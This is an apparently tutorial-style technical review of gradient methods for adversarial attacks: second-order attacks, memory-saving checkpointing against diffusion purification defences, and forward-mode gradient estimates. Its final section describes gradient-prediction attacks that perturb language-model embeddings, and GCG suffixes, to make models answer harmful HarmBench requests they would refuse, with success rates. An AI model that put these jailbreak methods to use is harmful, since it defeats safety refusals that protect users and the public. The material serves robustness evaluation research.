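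*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses such products to approximate H⁻¹g. Repeatedly multiplying g by H gives the vectors g, Hg, H²g and so on, whose combinations form a Krylov subspace. A standard algorithm, GMRES (generalised minimal residual), finds the combination δ for which Hδ is closest to g. It stops when the difference between Hδ and g falls below a chosen fraction of its initial size. The attacker then moves the image a short way along δ and repeats these steps.

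The approximation's gradient is zero where g + Hδ = 0, so the usual formula is δ = −H⁻¹g. Qian and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which helps the attack. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the input within one linear region, so −H⁻¹g minimizes the approximate loss, and H⁻¹g points in the opposite direction.

In the small network, with class 1 correct, g is 0.27 · (1, −1) and

```
H = 0.197 · [  1  -1 ]
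            [ -1   1 ]
```

The matrix H has no inverse, but Hg = 0.393g, so dividing g by 0.393 solves Hδ = g. The solution, (0.68, −0.68), changes the predicted class. It points in the same direction as the gradient, so the second derivatives affect only the step length here.

With more classes, the directions differ, but the rank of H within a linear region is still at most C − 1 for C classes. Nine products should therefore be enough for CIFAR-10 in exact arithmetic. Qian and colleagues needed 65 at a tolerance of 0.001, possibly because of rounding errors or gradient differences that crossed into other regions. At the same tolerance, they needed 43 products for MNIST and 746 for ImageNet.

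The paper reports that the attack matches PGD in fewer than four steps, while PGD takes 7 to 20. But each product requires another gradient, so four steps on CIFAR-10 take about 260 gradients. The paper also says the attack needs no extra storage and can use the same batch size as other attacks, but GMRES normally stores one vector per product. For ImageNet, 746 vectors take 0.45 GB per image, or 57 GB for a batch of 128.

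The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 classifiers, all adversarially trained with PGD, under three attacks with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Second-order attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55.9% | 49.1% | 30.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
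| ImageNet-100 | 55.4% | 48.7% | 40.3% |

The second-order attack was the strongest in all three tests, but its advantage over PGD may partly come from using many more gradients. It was also weaker than AutoAttack against some networks. One CIFAR-10 classifier trained with a second-order penalty kept 35% accuracy under the second-order attack but only 20% under AutoAttack.

Qian and colleagues' MNIST results are hard to reconcile with those of Croce and colleagues. Qian and colleagues report that FGSM with a limit of 8/255 per pixel reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 0.07%. Over 784 pixels, that limit allows a perturbation with an l2 length of at most 0.88. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, a normally trained network kept 47% accuracy under the strongest attack with an l2 limit of 1. The networks were different, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

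Qian and colleagues also trained networks on their second-order examples. ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 40.6% with PGD training to 46.0% with theirs on CIFAR-10, and from 48.7% to 53.0% on ImageNet-100.

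## The memory used by the backward pass

A VJP avoids storing the Jacobian, but reverse mode still has to store values from the forward pass. This activation memory grows with the length of the computation. If each layer of a network records a million 32-bit numbers, 100 layers take up 0.4 GB and 10,000 layers take up 40 GB. An attack on a single classifier rarely runs out of memory this way, but some defences run a large network hundreds of times before the image reaches the classifier, and attacks that backpropagate through all of those runs can.

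### Defences that clean the image first

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) present in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. DiffPure first adds noise to the incoming image x:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

where z is random noise and α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The added noise has to be strong enough to cover the adversarial perturbation but weak enough to leave the content of the image recognisable.

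Other defences use an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a number U(x), its energy, which is low for realistic images. Langevin sampling repeatedly moves the image towards lower energy and adds some noise:

x_next = x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + ηz,

where η sets the step size. One such defence takes 1,500 steps.

A white-box attacker has to differentiate through every step, and ordinary reverse mode stores each step's intermediate values. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) tested earlier attack code that did this on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. Its memory use grew linearly with the number of steps, and it could not reach 30 steps on a 48 GB RTX A6000 graphics card. This suggests that each step used at least about 1.6 GB, or 0.1 GB per image. At that rate, 1,000 steps would need 100 GB for a single image.

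### Checkpointing

Checkpointing saves only the state between steps, which for these defences is the partly cleaned image. It recomputes everything else:

1. Run all the steps without recording their intermediate values, but save the image at the start of each one.
2. Run the classifier on the cleaned image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that image.
3. Load the image saved at the start of the last step and run this step again, now recording its intermediate values.
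4. Carry the gradient back through the step with a VJP, then delete the recorded values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the step before, and so on back to the original image.

For example, suppose a computation squares a number three times, starting from 2. The forward pass saves 2, 4 and 16 and ends at 256. The derivative of x² is 2x, so the backward pass doubles the saved values, in reverse order, to get the factors 32, 8 and 4. Their product, 1,024, is the exact derivative. In a diffusion defence, each step is a pass through a large network instead of a squaring, and the network's intermediate values take up far more memory than the image itself.

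A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers and takes up 12 kB, so saving 1,000 such images takes about 12 MB. The backward pass also needs the intermediate values of one step, roughly 0.1 GB by the estimate above, so the total is about 0.11 GB instead of 100 GB. Ordinary reverse mode runs each step once forwards and once backwards. Checkpointing adds a second forward run, so the attack should take about 50% longer.

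Checkpointing doesn't have to save every state. If the software saves every k-th state, it must rebuild k steps at a time, and the memory for T steps is about

(T/k) · s + k · g,

where s is the size of a state and g is the size of one step's intermediate values. This is smallest when k is the square root of Ts/g. In an ordinary deep network where each layer's output is about as large as its recorded values, s equals g and the best k for 1,000 layers is about 32. The memory is then that of about 63 layers instead of 1,000. For the diffusion defence, s is thousands of times smaller than g, and the formula gives a k below 1. The attacker should therefore save every state.

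### Memory that stays constant on the graphics card

Kang and colleagues use the same procedure in DiffAttack, where they call it a segment-wise forwarding-backwarding algorithm, and apply it to both the steps that add noise and those that remove it. DiffAttack handled 1,000 steps with almost constant memory in the test where the earlier code could not reach 30 steps. They describe the memory as O(1), but explicitly exclude the saved images, whose total size grows with the number of steps.

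Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also describe their attack's memory as O(1). MEFA moves the saved images and random noise from each step to the computer's main memory, so memory use on the graphics card doesn't grow with the number of steps. For 1,500 Langevin steps on a CIFAR-10 image, the images and noise take up 37 MB of main memory. For an image of 150,528 numbers, 1,000 steps take up 1.2 GB, and an attack that processes 20 random purifications in parallel needs 24 GB.

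In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, ordinary backpropagation in PyTorch ran out of graphics card memory after 150 Langevin steps, whereas MEFA ran all 1,500. MEFA took about twice as long for the same number of steps. The extra forward pass was expected to add only 50%, and the rest may be because the attack also has to copy images to and from main memory.

Time is therefore the main remaining constraint. Hou, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimate that PGD with 20 to 100 steps requires roughly 40 to 200 times the computation of one evaluation of the network. By the arithmetic above, checkpointing raises this to 60 to 300 times. They also found that the hidden activations of a ResNet-18 change less and less from one PGD step to the next, and propose reusing some of them. This saves time but requires keeping activations between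 PGD steps, which uses some of the memory that checkpointing frees.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues avoid saving even the intermediate images. They treat the cleaning process as a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous change with random noise, and approximate its solution in many small steps. The adjoint method starts with the cleaned image and the loss gradient at that image, then solves a second equation backwards towards the noisy image. At each step, it reconstructs the previous image and updates the gradient with one VJP through the denoising network. It needs memory only for the current image and gradient, the computation of a single step, and whatever is required to reproduce the noise.

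The reconstructed images are only approximate. Suppose a step without noise replaces x by x − 0.1x². Starting from 1, the step gives 0.9, and its derivative is 1 − 0.2 · 1 = 0.8. Running the equation backwards from 0.9 adds 0.1 · 0.9² and gives 0.981 instead of 1. The backward calculation also evaluates the derivative at 0.9, which gives 0.82 instead of 0.8. Smaller steps reduce both errors. Nie and colleagues say that the gradient closely matches the true one if the solver's numerical error is small.

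*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) cites this dependence on the solver as a reason to question the original tests. It instead proposes a surrogate attack, which replaces the cleaning process with a version that has fewer denoising steps and differentiates that version directly. This saves time as well as memory, but the gradient belongs to a different process from the one the defender runs.

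The adjoint method also requires a differential equation, so it doesn't apply to defences that define their diffusion model as a fixed sequence of discrete steps. Before DiffAttack, attackers usually approximated the gradient for these defences with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the defence normally in the forward pass but replaces it with a simpler function in the backward pass. If that function is the identity, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it unchanged to the original image. The attacker doesn't need to store the defence's activations, but the gradient doesn't account for how the perturbation changes the defence's output.

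### Results with exact gradients

Du and colleagues tested MEFA on 510 CIFAR-10 images with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The diffusion defences used 100 denoising steps and the energy-based defence used 1,500 Langevin steps. Because the defences are random, the attack averaged its gradient over 20 purifications at each of 100 attack steps. The researchers then purified each final adversarial image another 50 times and averaged the classifier's scores to determine the predicted class.

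The table shows accuracy under attack. The figures marked "as first reported" come from the original papers, which used different images and scoring methods. The rescored figures come from running DiffAttack's code and scoring its adversarial images with the 50-purification test.

| Attack | Score-based diffusion (DiffPure) | Discrete diffusion | Energy-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method, as first reported | 70.64% | – | – |
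| DiffAttack, as first reported | 46.88% | 54.69% | – |
| DiffAttack, rescored by Du and colleagues | 61.57% | 67.65% | – |
| BPDA, run by Du and colleagues | 86.08% | 76.47% | 49.80% |
| MEFA | 42.75% | 35.29% | 6.08% |

MEFA was much stronger than DiffAttack when both were evaluated on the same test. Its advantage over the originally reported DiffAttack result on DiffPure is only about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The percentages that Kang and colleagues report for DiffPure are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they tested 64 images. With that sample size, the standard error of an accuracy near 47% is about 6 points.

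The two attacks differ in their losses as well as their memory use. MEFA differentiates only the classification loss. DiffAttack adds a second loss that pushes each partly cleaned image away from the noisy image at the same stage. This second loss is meant to supply gradients at intermediate steps, because the classification gradient may vanish or explode over thousands of layers. Du and colleagues also report that DiffAttack's code for score-based diffusion still uses the adjoint method. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of exact gradients from that of the different loss.

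To compare the approximate gradients more directly, Du and colleagues reran the adjoint and surrogate attacks with PGD. The surrogate attack reduced accuracy to 50.6% on the 510 images, while MEFA with PGD reduced it to 41.8%. The surrogate version also had lower accuracy before the attack, 87.1% compared with 93.3%. The surrogate attack took about 4 minutes per image and MEFA took 18, so the surrogate may be the better choice for an attacker with little time.

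The adjoint attack took longer than either, at 23 minutes per image, and left accuracy at 91.7%. The paper gives the sample size as 100 images, but the reported percentages aren't possible with 100 images and fit 60 exactly. In another experiment with 60 images, MEFA left accuracy at 55% to 58% in three runs. Those figures are probably a fairer comparison with the adjoint attack than the 42% on the full sample, and they are still far below 91.7%.

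Under an l2 limit of 0.5, exact gradients did not show the large advantage they had under the l-infinity limit. DiffPure kept 77.7% accuracy under MEFA, compared with the 78.6% first reported for the adjoint method and the 64.1% first reported for DiffAttack. Differences in the test settings may partly explain these results.

On ImageNet, with 100 images and an l-infinity limit of 4/255, MEFA reduced the accuracy of DiffPure to 22% with a ResNet-50 classifier and 34% with a WideResNet-50-2. Nie and colleagues reported 40.9% and 44.4% with the adjoint method, and Kang and colleagues reported 28.1% and 31.3% with DiffAttack. As on CIFAR-10, the earlier figures come from different tests.

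### An exact gradient that doesn't help

The 6.08% for the energy-based defence applies to a model that Du and colleagues trained themselves with a smooth activation function. The original model used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. In their evaluation, the original model's accuracy was 53.5%, close to the 54.9% its creators had reported under BPDA.

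The formula for a Langevin step explains the difference. Differentiating it gives the Jacobian

I − (η²/2) · H,

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of U. A network with leaky ReLU is piecewise linear, so H is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between linear regions, where it is undefined. The Jacobian of every step is then the identity. An exact VJP through 1,500 steps returns the same vector it started with, just as BPDA does with the identity as its replacement.

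The gradient of U changes only in jumps, when the image crosses a boundary, and derivatives don't capture those jumps. The smooth activation spreads each jump over a short range, which makes H nonzero. MEFA's result therefore shows that the smooth model is vulnerable, but comparing 6.08% with 54.9% overstates what checkpointing achieved against the original defence.

### Errors in recomputation

Checkpointing returns the exact gradient only if the second run of each step repeats the first. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found several faults in earlier attack code for diffusion defences, including a mismatch in the time values passed to the denoising network. A widely used solver rounds these values internally, so checkpointing code that doesn't account for the rounding can give the network slightly different time values during the backward pass.

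A basic diffusion step adds random noise after the network has run, so the noise shifts the next image without affecting the step's derivative. If the software has saved every image, it can therefore compute the correct VJP with any noise. It needs the original noise if it saved only some of the images and has to recompute those in between, or if the defence uses the noise in a more complicated way.

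A more serious fault affects guided defences, which refer back to the original input while they clean the image. Suppose each step takes the average of the current image and the input x. After two steps, the result is

0.25 · (starting image) + 0.75 · x.

If the starting image is x itself, the derivative with respect to x is 1. Code that follows only the chain of saved images returns 0.25 and omits the other 0.75. Some recent defences start from pure noise and use the input only as guidance. The true derivative is then 0.75, but the same code returns zero, so the defence appears impossible to attack with gradients. To avoid this, the backward pass must add up the input's contributions from every step. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so this may also require second derivatives.

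Exact derivatives can still be unreliable if the attacker averages too few random purifications. Kassis and colleagues purify up to 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 image in parallel, whereas earlier code often processed them one at a time. *ADBM* (2024) also found earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and emphasises using enough attack steps and samples. Checkpointing makes large samples more practical. At 0.1 GB per image and step, 128 copies need about 13 GB on the graphics card.

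With these corrections, Kassis and colleagues report that the accuracy of diffusion defences falls below 17.19%. This figure isn't comparable with MEFA's 42.75%, because they count an attack as successful if any one of several purifications leads to a wrong label. If each purification of an image had a 90% chance of leading to the correct label, the chance that all ten out of ten would do so would be only 35%. Averaging the scores of many purifications would probably still give that image the correct label. The stricter measure suits a service where an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly.

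Kassis and colleagues also dispute the need for DiffAttack's extra loss. In their experiments, adding such losses disrupted the optimisation, and standard attacks with corrected gradients did better.

### Random directions in forward mode

Forward mode doesn't store activations for a backward pass, so even 1,000 denoising steps would take only about twice the memory of an ordinary evaluation. But one pass returns only g · v, the slope of the loss along a chosen direction v, where g is the full input gradient.

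An attacker can turn this number into an estimate of the gradient by choosing v at random and multiplying it by the slope:

ĝ = (g · v)v.

If each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, entry i of the estimate is

ĝᵢ = gᵢ + Σ gⱼvᵢvⱼ, where the sum runs over all j other than i.

As with the random-sign estimate of row lengths, the sum averages to zero, so the estimate is correct on average. In the small network from the first section, the gradient that reduces class 1's lead is (1, −1). The direction v = (1, 1) has a slope of 0 and gives the estimate (0, 0), while v = (1, −1) has a slope of 2 and gives (2, −2). The average of these two estimates is (1, −1), which equals the gradient.

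The variance of entry i is the sum of gⱼ² over all the other entries. Adding this up over all n entries counts each squared entry n − 1 times, so the expected squared error of the whole estimate is

(n − 1) · ‖g‖².

The error grows with the number of inputs, even if the length of the gradient stays the same. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, the typical error of one estimate is 55 times as long as the gradient. Averaging K independent estimates divides the squared error by K, so it takes 3,071 passes to make the typical error as long as the gradient. The attacker can compute the exact gradient in 3,072 passes by using the unit vectors instead. Checkpointing also gives the exact gradient, with one forward pass, one recomputation and one backward pass.

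An attacker may not need an accurate gradient. In the linear approximation, a short step along ĝ never lowers the loss, because ĝ · g = (g · v)². But even after averaging 100 estimates for a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between the average and the true gradient is only about 0.18, so a small step along the average under an l2 limit raises the loss about 18% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient.

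*Scaling Forward Gradient with Local Losses* (Ren, Kornblith and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar variance for training network weights, with normally distributed directions instead of random signs. For a layer with p inputs and q outputs, a random change to the weights has pq dimensions. A random change to the outputs has only q dimensions, which reduces the variance by a factor of about p. The paper then reduces the variance further by dividing the network into parts with separate losses.

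An attacker could use the same idea on a network with a narrow layer. For the autoencoder with a code of 100 numbers, 100 forward-mode passes through the decoder give the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the code. One VJP through the encoder then gives the gradient with respect to the input, so only the encoder's activations need to be stored. This wouldn't help against the diffusion defences, because the image stays at full size at every step.

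### Predicting the gradient

An attacker with many inputs to perturb can train a separate model to predict the gradient. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) run the network up to an intermediate layer and estimate the input gradient as Ah + b, where h is the vector of that layer's hidden values. They fit the matrix A and the vector b by linear regression on examples whose exact gradients come from ordinary backward passes, and the attack itself then needs no backward pass.

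In tests on language models, the attack perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model, to make the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. With one-step FGSM on Qwen3-4B, the number of successful attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11, an increase of 532%. The success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but the attacker could try 60.5 perturbations per second instead of 5.1. Skipping the backward pass alone should save only about half the time. Much of the remaining speed-up presumably comes from stopping the forward pass early.

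The predicted gradients were much less useful for attacks with several steps. The table gives success rates on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Model | FGSM, exact | FGSM, predicted | PGD, 10 steps, exact | PGD, 10 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

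PGD with exact gradients was far stronger than FGSM on all three models. When the gradients were predicted, PGD's extra steps added little or nothing, which Ciosek and colleagues attribute to errors that build up from one step to the next. Predicting gradients therefore suits an attacker who wants many successes quickly, but it would make a poor test of how robust a model is.

Predicted gradients work better when the attack can check the changes they suggest. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a short text to a prompt and uses gradients to propose replacements for individual tokens, the units of text that the model processes. It then computes the exact loss for each candidate and uses those losses to choose one. With predicted gradients, GCG succeeded about as often as with exact ones and produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second, except in one test where neither version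 succeeded.

The predictor has to be trained for a particular model, layer, attack objective and type of prompt. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, training took 159 to 260 seconds, and the attacker had to perturb between 1,280 and 2,113 prompts before the method saved time overall. Training also needs the activation memory of ordinary backward passes, so an attacker who can't fit a backward pass in memory would still need checkpointing to obtain the training examples.
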